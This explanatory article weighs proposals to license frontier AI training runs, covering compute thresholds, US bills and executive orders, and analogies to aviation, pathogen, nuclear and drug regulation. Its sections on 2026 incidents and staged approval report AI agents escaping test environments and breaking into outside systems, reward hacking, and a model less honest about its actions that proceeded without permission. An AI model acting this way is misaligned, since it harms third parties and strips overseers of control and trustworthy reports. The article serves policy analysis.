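# Proposals to license frontier AI training runs before they begin

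## What is a license to train an AI model?

A license to train an AI model, or training license, is government permission that a developer must have before it can lawfully start a large training run, the computation that produces a model. The United States does not issue such licenses. Legislators, academics and think tanks have proposed several licensing schemes since 2023, when Senators Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley published a framework for licensing developers of advanced AI. The schemes differ considerably in what a developer would need permission for and when. Most concern frontier models, which are general-purpose models at or near the highest capability reached so far. A developer may also need copyright licenses from the owners of the text or images it trains on, but those are private contracts.

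### How developers train a model

A language model is a very large set of numbers, called weights, that determine its output for a given input. Training sets these weights. Before training begins, the developer chooses an architecture (the structure of the network) and settings such as the number of layers, then gathers and cleans the data. Cleaning can discard nearly all of the data. For GPT-3, its 2020 model, OpenAI cut one collection of web pages from 45 terabytes to 570 gigabytes, according to *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*, a law-journal article by Pistillo, Van Arsdale and colleagues on regulating AI by the size of the training run.

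In pretraining, the first stage, a program feeds passages of text into the network, the network predicts the next token (a word or part of a word), and the program measures the error and adjusts the weights slightly to reduce it. Repeating this over an enormous body of text produces a model that can translate, summarize and write code. Fine-tuning continues the process on a smaller set of examples the developer has picked for a purpose, such as questions paired with good answers. In reinforcement learning, the model produces whole answers, people or an automatic check score them, and the program adjusts the weights to make high-scoring kinds of answers more likely.

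A frontier run can take several months. Developers commonly save checkpoints during the run, which are copies of the partly trained model that they can test to see how training is going. *Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023), a white paper whose contributors included academics and staff of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft, suggests that it may be sensible to make companies test for dangerous abilities on these checkpoints. A government can therefore step in during a run, as well as at its start and end.

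### Counting the computation

The size of a training run is measured in floating-point operations (FLOP), each a single arithmetic step on numbers in the format computers use for decimals. Pistillo and colleagues compare FLOP to the distance a car has traveled, and a chip's speed, in operations per second, to how fast the car goes. A compute threshold is an amount of training computation above which a rule applies. The threshold that recurs in American proposals is 10^26 FLOP, more than 300 times the roughly 3 × 10^23 FLOP used to train GPT-3. How well such a threshold identifies dangerous models is disputed.

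A training run takes C / (P × u) seconds, where C is the total number of operations, P is the computing cluster's peak speed in operations per second, and u is the share of that peak the cluster reaches in practice. For example, an invented company, Larkfield, plans a run of 3 × 10^26 FLOP on a cluster with a peak of 10^20 operations per second. If the cluster reaches a third of its peak, the run takes 9 × 10^6 seconds, or about 104 days. A run that starts on 1 March would end around 13 June, and Larkfield hopes to release the model on 1 September.

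Larkfield's figure includes everything from pretraining through reinforcement learning, but Pistillo and colleagues found no agreed standard for what to count. Most published estimates cover only the final pretraining run and leave out trial runs and fine-tuning. The European Union's AI Act counts all computation meant to improve a model before its release, including the computation used to make synthetic training data. The difference hardly mattered when fine-tuning cost less than 1% as much as the original training, a figure the article takes from a 2023 review. It may matter more for models that developers now train at length by reinforcement learning, since a law that counted only pretraining would leave out part of their training.

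A training run of this size requires planning. Larkfield must secure thousands of specialized chips, a data center with the power to run them, a cleaned dataset and the money for all of it, and it must settle the size of the model and the dataset before training begins. It can therefore estimate the run's FLOP in advance, and Pistillo and colleagues list this among the attractions of computation as a basis for regulation. Others, including the cluster's owner, may also learn of the plan. The finished model's abilities are harder to predict. Performance tends to rise with computation, but with occasional surprising leaps, and Anderljung and colleagues treat the unexpected appearance of dangerous abilities as one of the main difficulties in regulating frontier models. An official reading Larkfield's plans before the run would know its size fairly well but would have only a forecast of what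 the model could do.

### A ladder of government powers

Anderljung and colleagues discuss several ways for a government to oversee frontier developers, from reporting duties up to licenses. With an outright ban added at the top, the options form a rough ladder:

- Notification: the developer tells the government about a run, and the government has no power to refuse it.
- Registration: the developer must enter itself or its model in an official register, which accepts any complete entry.
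- Self-certification: the developer declares that it meets a safety standard and answers for the declaration if it proves false.
- Audit: an outside examiner, public or private, checks the developer or its model against a standard.
- Deployment license: the developer may train freely but needs permission to release or sell the finished model.
- Training license: the developer needs permission before the run starts.
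- Outright ban: nobody may carry out the run, and there is no permission to apply for.

Under a notification rule, Larkfield sends a regulator a form in February giving the planned FLOP, the dates, the location of the cluster and perhaps its precautions against theft. It starts training on 1 March, whether or not anyone has read the form. Under registration, the regulator can also send back an incomplete entry, and an unregistered training run is itself an offense, but no official judges whether the run is dangerous. Under self-certification, Larkfield signs a statement, for instance that it has assessed the risks of the run and secured the weights. It must sign by 1 March if the law requires the statement before training, or in the summer if the standard covers only finished models. Anderljung and colleagues describe a voluntary form of self-certification and doubt that it would be enough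 for frontier models.

In an audit, an outside examiner might test a checkpoint in April and the finished model in late June, and Larkfield would have to provide access and records. The law would determine what happens after a bad finding. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, circulated a draft federal bill in 2026 that relies heavily on audits. According to Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026), evaluators registered with the Department of Commerce would review each large developer and report an imminent grave risk within 72 hours. The evaluators could not halt anything themselves. Only the department could seek to block a model, and it would have to persuade a federal judge.

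Under a deployment license, Larkfield trains its model from March to June without needing permission, then submits its test results to the regulator and waits. If the regulator has not decided by 1 September, the release is delayed. But by then the model is already on Larkfield's servers, where employees can use it and a thief could copy it.

Under a training license, a developer waits for approval before training rather than after it. If Larkfield plans to start training on 1 March, it would have to apply months earlier, say in October, describing the run, its security and the capabilities it expects the model to have. If approval comes late, an expensive cluster stands idle or does other work. The regulator can test Larkfield's earlier models and inspect its buildings, but it can't test the new model because it doesn't exist yet.

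A ban is simpler than a license if the law sets the limit as a number of FLOP, because Larkfield only has to cancel any run above it. A ban on models with certain abilities is harder to obey, because Larkfield must predict before training whether its run would produce one, and it has no regulator's approval to rely on if it predicts wrong.

Laws can combine these powers, and some powers do not fit on the ladder. Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) describes the FRONTIER Act, a House bill from Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan that would let the Secretary of Commerce issue an emergency order suspending the development or use of a model that presents an "imminent catastrophic risk". This power is not a license, because Larkfield could train its model unless Commerce intervened. Under a training license, Larkfield would have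 to get the regulator's approval first and bear any delay. An emergency order instead requires the government to notice the danger and justify intervening.

### Licensing the company or licensing the run

A training license can apply to the developer or to the training run. Anderljung and colleagues make this distinction in a footnote, between licensing an entity and licensing an activity.

With a company license, Larkfield applies once. The regulator reviews its security, management and procedures for assessing risk. If the regulator approves, Larkfield may carry out this run and later ones as long as it keeps to the conditions. Banking works broadly like this in the European Union, where a bank needs a license to operate and the supervisor can revoke it. With a run license, Larkfield applies separately for the March run and the next one, and the regulator reviews each model, including its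 size, data and expected abilities.

A company license mostly covers things that already exist and that an inspector can check, such as locks, staff and records. It also spares Larkfield a new wait before each run. Its weakness is that regulators may approve the company based on its conduct with ordinary models, even though its next run is ten times larger. A run license addresses that problem, but only if someone can say something useful about a model before it is trained. Anderljung and colleagues list examples of what a development license might require, such as protecting the model against theft, keeping registers of risks and incidents, and assessing risk before each new run. A company license could include all of these as standing conditions, without any official approving the March run in particular.

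A regulator could also mix these designs by licensing Larkfield as a company, requiring notice of every run, and reserving individual approval for runs far larger than any Larkfield has done before. A proposal that refers only to "licensing AI developers" therefore leaves open whether a licensed company would ever need permission for a specific run.

### What US law requires

As of 1 December 2026, no US law requires a developer to hold a license before it trains an AI model.

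The closest thing to a federal rule on training was a reporting requirement. On 30 October 2023, President Biden signed Executive Order 14110 (Federal Register, 2023). Section 4.2 directed the Secretary of Commerce to require reports from companies that were developing, or showed an intent to develop, potential "dual-use foundation models", roughly the most capable general-purpose models with possible military or other dangerous uses. The companies had to describe their "ongoing or planned" training, how they protected it against sophisticated attackers, who held the model weights, and how the model performed in red-team tests, in which testers try to elicit harmful behavior. Until Commerce wrote its own definitions, the requirement covered models trained with more than 10^26 operations, or more than 10^23 if the training data consisted mainly of biological sequences. Owners of very large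 computing clusters, with a theoretical peak of 10^20 operations per second, had to report their existence and location.

Larkfield would have had to report both its run and its cluster. It would not have needed to wait for approval, because the section gave Commerce no power to refuse a run. On the ladder, this is notification with some disclosure of test results.

The order lasted less than fifteen months, until President Trump revoked it on 20 January 2025 through Executive Order 14148 (White House, *House Document 119-28*, 2025).

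President Trump's Executive Order 14409 of 2 June 2026 calls for a voluntary review of frontier models. Its text, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), directs agencies to design a framework under which developers can give the government access to certain models for up to 30 days before releasing them to other trusted partners. The National Security Agency decides which models qualify, based on their abilities in cyberattack and defense. The review takes place close to release, not before training. Section 3(c) adds that nothing in the section authorizes a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for developing or releasing models. This limits what officials can do under the order, but Congress could still pass a licensing law. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced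 Artificial Intelligence* also describes the order as stopping short of formal licensing. According to NHPR's *Trump signs AI safety order seeking voluntary review of new models* (2026), officials had been alarmed by Anthropic's announcement in April that it would limit the release of its Mythos Preview model, which could find and exploit software vulnerabilities.

In September 2026, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced a bill that goes much further, the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act. According to their summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, the bill would permanently ban systems that match or exceed human abilities across a broad range of tasks. It would also pause other advanced development until a new federal agency has set rules and a process for reviewing models. The summary does not say whether each training run would then need approval.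 *A new bill could ban powerful AI in the US*, in Tom's Guide, reports that companies would need authorization to develop qualifying models. Wilkins (2026), in *Democrats Considering Crackdown That Would Require Government Permission to Train AI Models*, calls the result a permitting process in all but name.

The bill was still in committee in November. The AI Kill Switch Act, which would let the Department of Homeland Security order a slowdown or shutdown of the most powerful systems after certain incidents, was also in committee, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026). Democrats won both houses of Congress that month, and Trahan was rewriting the FRONTIER Act. But on 1 December, Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026) judged in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* that the shape of any AI legislation was still unclear. Crowell & Moring expect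 the split between a Democratic Congress and a Republican White House to make the scope and timing of new laws uncertain.

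## Why require permission before training, and do other industries do it?

Governments usually license a dangerous product just before it goes on sale. Anderljung and colleagues consider a deployment license closer to that practice and suggest that a development license could supplement it. The paper's 24 contributors do not necessarily endorse all of its claims.

### Four reasons to start at development

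A supervisor who finds that a developer has broken safety rules can fine it, publish its name or bar it from the market, but none of these penalties undoes the harm if a dangerous model has already escaped. Anderljung and colleagues therefore treat licensing as the more preventive tool, and they give four reasons why requiring a license at release may be too late.

The first is theft. Someone can steal or leak a model before its release, and running a model costs far less than training one, so many more people could misuse a frontier model than could build it. The paper cites LLaMA, a language model whose weights Meta shared with approved researchers in February 2023. Within a week, users had posted the weights on several websites. That leak followed a limited release, so it is better evidence of how fast copies spread than of how thieves get in. A training license would let a regulator require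 good security before there is anything to steal, although the regulator may not need to do so before training starts. Larkfield's weights would be nearly worthless in the first week of March and perhaps worth stealing by May, so an inspection in April might protect them almost as well as one in February.

Second, before a developer releases a model, paid testers try early versions and employees use them in their work, which blurs the line between development and deployment.

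Third, some models never reach the public. Larkfield might use its model to design new chips and sell only the designs, so it would never need a deployment license. Legislators could close part of this gap without licensing training if they defined deployment to include a company's internal use.

The fourth reason, which the authors call an added benefit, is that a regulator who oversees development learns about the technology sooner and can adapt the rules faster. This is the weakest argument for a license in particular, because a notification rule would give the regulator much of the same information. A license does add some leverage, since Larkfield can hardly ignore a question from an official who can refuse its March run.

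### When the authors think licensing is justified

Anderljung and colleagues would require licenses only for the highest-risk activities, and only if there is evidence of potential large-scale harm and other kinds of regulation appear inadequate. In 2023 they thought that licensing existing models could burden developers out of proportion to the danger.

They also worried about acting too early. The tests for dangerous abilities were immature, and a law that specified them could be hard to update. An agency without enough expert staff would depend on the companies for information. Badly targeted rules could slow safety research, which would worsen the problem the rules were meant to solve. They recommended keeping the burden as light as possible and subsidizing smaller organizations. They listed as open questions whether companies would move abroad and whether a government might abuse its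 power over who can build advanced models. A training license would require identifying risks in advance, and they doubted how well anyone could do that.

### What happened in 2026

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking ability escaped their test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. An agent is a model that carries out multi-step tasks using tools such as a web browser or a command line. *OpenAI Reveals How AI Agents Breached Hugging Face* (Underhill, 2026) reports that most of the activity came from an internal research model that OpenAI had never intended to release. OpenAI traced the behavior to more than two months before the break-in, according to *OpenAI: Agent behavior that led to Hugging Face intrusion formed in May* (CyberScoop, 2026).

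Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes three cases in which Claude models gained unauthorized access to real computer systems. In a fourth case, Claude Mythos 5 took unauthorized actions on the live internet during a cybersecurity test at the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models.

These events support part of the 2023 argument. A model harmed an outside company before release, and a deployment license would not have applied to a research model that OpenAI planned to keep in-house. The Anthropic cases are weaker evidence because they happened in tests run by outside evaluators, with the models' cyber safeguards deliberately switched off, and some of Anthropic's partners already had access to Mythos 5. None of the four cases involved a stolen model, so they are not evidence for the first reason.

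The licensing conditions that Anderljung and colleagues set are also closer to being met than in 2023, when they thought no existing model was dangerous enough. The abilities they considered dangerous enough included hacking that could cause catastrophic harm. In *Path to Astra* (2026), OpenAI rates its Astra model at the highest level on its own scale for hacking ability. The company says that Astra, given the right tools and access, can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and work out how to exploit them without a person guiding each step. Anderljung and colleagues' second condition, that other regulation looks inadequate, is harder to judge because the United States has not tried mandatory safety standards for frontier training.

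Both companies then paused some of their training. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) reports a two-week pause in reinforcement learning on its latest models intended for release. OpenAI held its largest planned run for longer while it gathered evidence from smaller ones, and restarted it on 28 August. Anthropic paused its riskier reinforcement learning environments (the practice tasks a model trains on) for several weeks. In Fortune, Nolan (2026) described Anthropic as the second of the leading developers to disclose such a pause. OpenAI paused training again in September, after an agent got through a gap in its internet restrictions and queried a public chatbot.

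The pauses show that companies will sometimes stop without being ordered to, at considerable cost, but they do not settle whether the government should license training. OpenAI and Anthropic acted after the incidents, and each decided alone what to pause and when to resume. Anthropic itself wants the industry to adopt a verifiable way to coordinate its pace.

A training license might have helped prevent the incidents by improving containment. Anthropic admits that it relied largely on one layer of defense, the configuration of the test environment, where it needed several. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) now recommends that developers train frontier models with no live internet access, and an official could check for that before a run begins. However, a law could require isolation without prior approval, and inspectors could enforce it with fines. A license would do better only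 if officials caught a weakness that the company had missed. A license that covered only Anthropic's own buildings would not have covered its three July cases, which took place in an outside evaluator's environment.

A license would have done less to change how the models behaved. In a later assessment of its incidents, Anthropic says its own pre-release audits did not warn it of misalignment this severe, meaning behavior this far from what its developers intended. An official reading a license application months earlier would have had less evidence than those auditors, who could examine the finished model.

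Training plans also change during a run. By spring 2026 Anthropic was producing practice environments faster than it could check them. In April it froze changes for about a month and flagged more than 10% of the environments in use for problems such as broken tasks or scoring that a model could cheat. If an official had approved Larkfield's list of environments in February, it could be out of date by May.

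### Test flights and dangerous pathogens

Anderljung and colleagues acknowledge that few industries need approval at the development stage. They name two American examples, experimental aircraft and dangerous biological agents.

A company can design a new airplane and build a prototype without permission from the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), but it needs an experimental certificate before the prototype flies. The applicant states the purpose of the experiment, estimates how many flights or how much time it will take, names the area where the airplane will fly and supplies drawings or photographs of it. FAA inspectors can examine the airplane and ask for anything else they need to protect the public. Under the certificate, the pilot cannot carry paying passengers and must stay inside an assigned test area until flights there have shown that the aircraft is controllable and has no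 hazardous characteristics. To sell the design, the company must go through a second, far more demanding review based on data from ground and flight tests.

The FAA therefore decides about an aircraft that already exists. For Larkfield, the nearest equivalent would be permission to connect a partly trained model to outside systems, the step at which several of the 2026 incidents went wrong. Unlike a prototype aircraft, which stays in its hangar until someone flies it, a model in reinforcement learning may already be writing code and using tools while its developer is still building it, so its construction can overlap with the equivalent of a test flight.

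The Federal Select Agent Program covers pathogens and toxins that could seriously threaten public health or agriculture, such as the bacterium that causes anthrax. The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention and the Department of Agriculture run it together. A laboratory must register before it can possess a listed agent. Its application lists the agents, the people who will handle them, the rooms and the planned work. The laboratory must also have written plans for biosafety, security and emergencies. The FBI checks those people for disqualifying facts, such as certain criminal records. Inspectors visit the laboratory, and a registration lasts at most three years.

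Most of this evidence concerns people, buildings and procedures, as it would under a company license. But the government already knows what anthrax does and has put it on a list, while no one can list the abilities of a model that does not exist yet.

A few experiments also need separate approval. For example, a laboratory must get permission before making a listed pathogen resistant to a drug that doctors use against it, if the pathogen is not known to acquire that resistance naturally. Officials judge the product from a written description before it exists, as they would under a run license. They can do this because the scientist is trying to produce one particular trait. Larkfield, by contrast, is trying to make a model better at nearly everything, and the model might gain a dangerous skill as well.

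### Nuclear plants and first human trials

Nuclear power licensing comes closest to a training license. Under the traditional American procedure, a company needs a construction permit before it builds a plant and an operating license before it runs it.

A company applying for a permit to build a nuclear reactor files a preliminary safety analysis report, which describes the site and the main features of the design, estimates how the plant would behave in normal operation and in accidents, and sets out the company's qualifications. The design can be incomplete, but if a safety feature still needs research, the company must say so and describe a program to resolve the question before construction ends. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) can issue the permit if it finds reasonable assurance that the company will answer the open questions in time and can build and operate the plant at that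 site without undue risk to the public. The permit generally does not approve the safety of any particular design feature. Before the company can operate the reactor, it must file a final safety analysis report, and the NRC must review it.

The weakness of this approach was apparent early on. In 1956 the Atomic Energy Commission, the NRC's predecessor, issued a construction permit for the Fermi 1 reactor in Michigan, although its own advisory committee thought there was too little information to be sure the reactor could operate safely there. Labor unions sued. In 1961 the Supreme Court upheld the permit, reasoning that the commission could wait until the operating stage to make a definitive safety finding. Justice William O. Douglas, dissenting, warned that once a company had spent millions on a plant, the momentum would be on its side and not the public's. Fermi 1 received an operating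 license, and in 1966 part of its fuel melted, though without a significant release of radiation to the public.

Larkfield could file a similar preliminary report in February, covering its design, its security and the questions it has yet to answer. As Douglas feared, it would have spent a lot by the second review. But training a model differs from building a reactor in two important ways. Reactor designers can calculate heat, pressure and the rate of a chain reaction from established physics, so the NRC's reviewers can check their calculations. AI developers have no comparable theory for predicting a model's particular abilities from its training plan. A new reactor also holds no nuclear fuel during construction, so the company can finish building it and stop there without having created the main hazard. A model becomes more capable throughout its training, and there may be no obvious point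 at which it becomes dangerous.

In 1989 the NRC added a procedure that combines the construction permit and the operating license. It gives the company more certainty before it builds but requires a much more complete design at the start. An AI developer could not provide an equivalent, because it learns much of what its model can do only by training it.

A drug company can invent a drug and study it in cells and animals without approval from the Food and Drug Administration (FDA). Before giving it to people, the company must file an investigational new drug application. This includes the results of the animal studies, details of the drug's chemistry and manufacture, any earlier experience in humans and a detailed plan for the trial. The company can start the trial 30 days after the FDA receives the application, without formal approval, unless the agency orders a clinical hold.

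Legislators could copy this for AI. Larkfield would file by 30 January and start on 1 March unless an official objected. That would be stronger than notification, and quicker and more predictable than a license with no deadline. But an overworked agency would let runs through by failing to read the files.

The first human trial of a drug still depends on a prediction, even though the drug exists. Researchers commonly take the highest dose that caused no harmful effects in animals, adjust it for body size and divide by a safety factor, often ten. The first trials usually involve 20 to 80 people, and researchers raise the dose gradually. In March 2006, researchers in London gave six healthy men an experimental antibody called TGN1412, at about one five-hundredth of the dose that had appeared safe in animals. British regulators had cleared the trial. All six men survived but suffered multiple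 organ failure. The researchers had dosed them within minutes of one another, and European regulators later advised spacing out the first doses.

Anderljung and colleagues suggest avoiding large jumps in capability between AI models as a similar precaution. A standard could limit each run to some multiple of the computation used to train the largest model already known to be safe, adjusted for more efficient algorithms. If that model had used 10^26 FLOP and the limit were a factor of three, Larkfield's 3 × 10^26 run would only just qualify. The limit would not guarantee safety, but it would keep each model fairly close to one that people have tested.

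### Why drug-style approval fits AI badly

People who propose licensing AI most often have the FDA in mind as a model. Anderljung and colleagues cite a January 2022 poll in which 52% of respondents supported a regulator that would approve certain AI systems in advance, much as the FDA approves drugs. The 2024 report *Certified Safe* works out such a regime in detail and urges policymakers to consider it seriously.

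Daniel Carpenter, a Harvard political scientist and historian of the FDA, and Carson Ezell examine the comparison in *An FDA for AI?* (2024). They use the term "approval regulation" for a system in which the government requires experiments on a product and bases its licensing decision at least partly on the results. They conclude that a simple copy of this system would suit frontier AI poorly, and identify four mismatches.

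One difficulty is defining the product. A drug company sells a fixed molecule, and the FDA approves it for stated diseases at stated doses. An AI developer can fine-tune a model after release, and customers can connect it to new tools, so it is unclear whether approval would cover the original weights, every modified copy, or the whole system a customer builds.

Another is deep uncertainty about the harms. In a trial with thousands of patients, researchers can estimate how often a drug damages the liver. Nobody can give a comparable figure for the chance that a model helps cause a catastrophe. Economists call this Knightian uncertainty, after Frank Knight, who distinguished risks with known odds from situations where they are unknown.

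The risks of AI may also spread. A bad drug mostly injures the people who take it, and doctors can stop prescribing it, but someone who obtains a model's weights can copy them to any number of machines, and an attack on one computer network can reach others. The last difficulty is deciding who should apply for a license and who should answer for any harm, because one company may train the model, another may fine-tune it and a third may build the product that causes the harm.

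Carpenter and Ezell remain open to approval regulation in the future. They think governments can learn from other kinds of AI rules, and that better testing methods could overcome some of these problems.

The FDA can examine a drug and the FAA an airplane, but before a training run, Larkfield's regulator could examine only Larkfield's earlier models, which may not show how the next one will behave. OpenAI built a test based on the Hugging Face incident to see whether a model given very hard hacking tasks would attack the surrounding security systems instead. GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier model with its usual safeguards removed, tried to do so in 56% of the tests, while Astra never did. But OpenAI canceled the release of Astra's successor, GPT-6.1 Astra, after it did worse than Astra on alignment tests, according to a Wall Street Journal report quoted by Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) in *Astra 6.1 Pulled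 As Insufficiently Aligned*. The successor was less honest with users about what it had done, and it sometimes went ahead with a task without asking permission.

### Approval in stages

Supporters of licensing can reply that a regulator does not have to decide everything before training. Drug companies must provide more evidence as their trials grow, and nuclear companies need a second license before they operate a plant. An AI regulator could likewise let a run begin on limited evidence and then test the model at each stage.

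Larkfield might need approval in February for its security and its training plan. By April, pretraining would have produced a checkpoint, which an examiner would test. Further reviews would come before reinforcement learning with access to tools, before employees used the model in their work, and before release.

OpenAI already does a version of this internally. A model must pass a safety review to move from research to internal deployment, and another to move to external deployment. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (2026) also argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documents before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. The company hopes these documents will eventually become safety cases, the evidence-based arguments about risk used in aviation and nuclear power, but it admits that they will be hard to make as rigorous for AI.

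Bu Shuqing (2026), in a Chinese-language article for Wallstreetcn, describes how the guidelines would work at OpenAI. A second employee writes a dissent that looks for flaws in the safety case, and the training team must answer it. Senior leaders, including the heads of research and safety and the chief scientist, then review the case, and any one of them can veto the run. Training stops automatically if nobody responds in time to a high-priority alarm. This resembles a run license with several checkpoints, except that all the decision-makers work for OpenAI. Under a government license, someone outside the company would hold at least one of those vetoes.

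Reviewing a run in stages can delay it. If Larkfield's cluster stood idle for three one-week reviews, a run of 104 days would take 125, about a fifth longer. The regulator could avoid most of the delay by letting training continue during the tests and ordering a return to an earlier checkpoint if the results were bad. Developers can already return to earlier checkpoints. Anthropic did so in February 2026, after it saw signs that its Mythos Preview model was learning to win rewards without doing the assigned tasks. It discarded three days of reinforcement learning and resumed from a checkpoint saved before the behavior appeared.

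Later reviews would also catch some problems that a review before training would miss. OpenAI says that the behavior behind the Hugging Face break-in had emerged by May, so an examiner with access to its research environment in June might have found it. Examiners could inspect the training tasks as well as the model. When Anthropic deliberately trained a model on 80 environments that allowed cheating, the model tried to break out of its test environment in simulations and attacked simulated systems belonging to others. The company's production models did not misbehave to the same degree. The experiment gives officials a reason to ask which environments a developer plans to use, even before there is a model to test.

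Even so, examiners could miss dangerous behavior, as Anthropic's auditors did. They would also face the pressure Douglas described, because refusing approval in June would mean telling Larkfield to abandon months of work on a very expensive cluster.

With staged permits, officials could base the February decision mainly on security and containment, which inspectors can observe directly, and assess most dangerous abilities later, once examiners have a model to test. Officials would still need some forecast at the start to decide how far Larkfield could train before the first test.

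## What did Blumenthal and Hawley propose, and what has Congress kept of it?

On 16 May 2023 Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, told a Senate Judiciary subcommittee that he would set up an agency to grant and revoke licenses for AI work above a certain scale of capabilities. Richard Blumenthal, a Connecticut Democrat, chaired the subcommittee, and Josh Hawley of Missouri was its senior Republican.

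Altman suggested licensing and testing requirements for developing and releasing powerful models. Development would seem to include training, although he did not say when a developer would have to apply. He said Congress could decide which models the agency covers by setting a computation threshold, which would have to change as algorithms became more efficient. He preferred a threshold based on abilities, such as helping someone create a new biological agent, but admitted that this would be harder to write.

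Jason Matheny, president of the RAND Corporation, a research organization, had already asked the Senate's homeland security committee for a licensing regime in March. He wanted it to cover the models companies were building and the computation they used, and he wanted security guarantees before large models were deployed. In July, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, asked Blumenthal's subcommittee for a testing and auditing regime for new models. Congress has since moved much closer to Amodei's request than to Altman's or Matheny's.

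### The one-page framework

Blumenthal and Hawley published their one-page "Bipartisan Framework for U.S. AI Act" in September 2023. Licensing is the first of its five headings. A company would have to register with an independent oversight body if it built advanced general-purpose models, such as GPT-4, or AI for high-risk uses, such as facial recognition. To hold a license, a developer would have to maintain programs for risk management, pre-deployment testing, data governance and reporting harmful incidents. The body could audit companies seeking licenses, and its staff would have to follow conflict-of-interest rules.

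The page gives no compute threshold. It names GPT-4 only as an example, and its other example, facial recognition, takes far less computation to train, so the senators can't have meant the size of the run to be the only test. Applicants also don't have to forecast what a planned model will be able to do. Most importantly for a training license, the page doesn't specify when a company must have approval. The four conditions are programs that a company keeps up from year to year, which suggests a license for the company and not for each run. Larkfield would clearly need to register, but it could not tell from the page whether it needed its license before it began training in March or before it released the model in September.

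The Center for AI Policy, an advocacy group in Washington, supported the framework. Its *Strengths of Hawley and Blumenthal's Framework* (2023) describes a requirement that companies apply for and receive a license when developing models like GPT-4. The center wanted the eventual law to set specific criteria for which systems need a license and to include a fast track for models that clearly pose no catastrophic risk. It also wanted the limits to account for better algorithms, which let a developer get more capability from the same amount of computation.

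The center's list of what the licensing body should examine is hard to reconcile with approval before training. An official could review Larkfield's information security in February, before the run. But the center also asked for analyses of the model's ability to write malware, design biological weapons, copy itself and deceive people, and Larkfield could supply those only after it had done some training. A license that depended on them would have to come later, or in stages.

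The Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) at Georgetown University interpreted the framework as a check on AI tools before release. Its executive director had told the House Science Committee in June 2023 that the country might need a new agency "to license AI software". In its comments on the framework, CSET argued that Congress would first need to define the key elements of safety, responsibility and harm that companies should address before releasing their tools to the public. It offered its database of AI incidents as a starting point for cataloging harms. Without such definitions, officials would have no standard for deciding on a license, either before or after training.

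Congress has borrowed more from the rest of the page than from the licensing section. The senators wanted people harmed by AI to be able to sue the companies responsible. They also wanted developers to disclose the limitations and safety of their models, independent researchers to have access to data for evaluating those models, and the public to have access to a database of failures.

### Notice before training, a license before release

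In April 2024, Senators Mitt Romney, Jack Reed, Jerry Moran and Angus King filled in the missing details in a framework they sent to the leaders of the Senate's AI working group. It addressed only extreme risks from biological, chemical, nuclear and cyber attacks. It covered models trained with more than 10^26 operations that were either broadly capable or intended for use in one of those four fields.

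Under the framework, a developer would notify a federal oversight body before starting a run, protect the model against theft, and need a license before releasing it. Licenses would be tiered, so a low-risk model might be published openly while a riskier one went only to vetted customers. Larkfield would send its notice in February and train without waiting, then wait in the summer, when officials could test the finished model. This proposal separates training from release more clearly than any other that senators made in this period. Senator Maggie Hassan joined the four in turning the framework into a bill that December, but the bill lapsed when the Congress ended two weeks later, and Romney retired.

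### The 2025 bill

Hawley and Blumenthal left out the license when they introduced their bill on frontier models on 29 September 2025. The *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (US Senate, 2025) would create a testing program in the Department of Energy for systems trained with more than 10^26 operations. Developers would have to take part and give the department any information it needed on request, including code, training data, model weights and training details. Nobody could deploy a covered system without complying, and violations would carry a penalty of at least $1 million a day.

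The bill bars deployment, not training, and defines deployment as giving access to someone outside the developer's custody. Larkfield could train its model and use it internally indefinitely. The department could still request information before training began, because the definition of a developer includes a company "taking steps to initiate a training run". If Larkfield ignored a request in February, it could be fined but could still begin the run in March.

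Even at release, the bill does not create a deployment license. The department would test the model and give the developer a formal report on the risks it found, but release would not depend on a good result. A developer that cooperated fully could lawfully put the model on sale the day after receiving an alarming report.

The bill keeps licensing as a subject for study. Within 360 days of enactment, the Secretary of Energy would have to send Congress a plan for permanent oversight, including recommended "licensing requirements" based on the test data. The plan would also propose ways to monitor the use of AI hardware and computing power, since enforcing a training license would require such monitoring. The program would have to develop options for responding if superintelligence seems likely, including nationalization. The sponsors left licensing open but put a year of evidence-gathering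 first, and the bill's stated purposes include basing regulatory decisions on empirical testing.

The bill had not reached a vote a year later. Solender (2026), in *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill*, reported that the two senators were pressing congressional leaders to hold a vote. Their letter cited swarms of AI agents hacking into public systems and argued that "industry-led evaluations are not enough". By then Hawley had also taken up liability. Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for ‘rogue’ AI agents* (2026) covers a hearing on 30 September 2026 at which he promised a bill to hold companies liable for attacks by their agents. Crowell & Moring's November survey lists a bill from Hawley and Senator Chris Murphy, the AI Agent Accountability Act, which would let victims of hacking sue the agents' developers and operators but would not require those companies to get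 permission at any stage.

### The FRONTIER Act

In the House, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, took a different approach. Their FRONTIER Act grew out of a longer discussion draft from June 2026, the Great American AI Act. Its requirements increase with the developer's size and cover published model descriptions, risk-management plans, independent audits, incident reports and continuing assessments (Office of Representative Obernolte, *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act*, 23 July 2026).

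The only licenses in the bill are for auditors. According to WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?*, a new under secretary of commerce for AI security could license the independent organizations that assess developers. The Government Accountability Office would report every year on whether those organizations were independent of the AI industry, according to *Frontier Act Section by Section* (Office of Representative Trahan, 2026).

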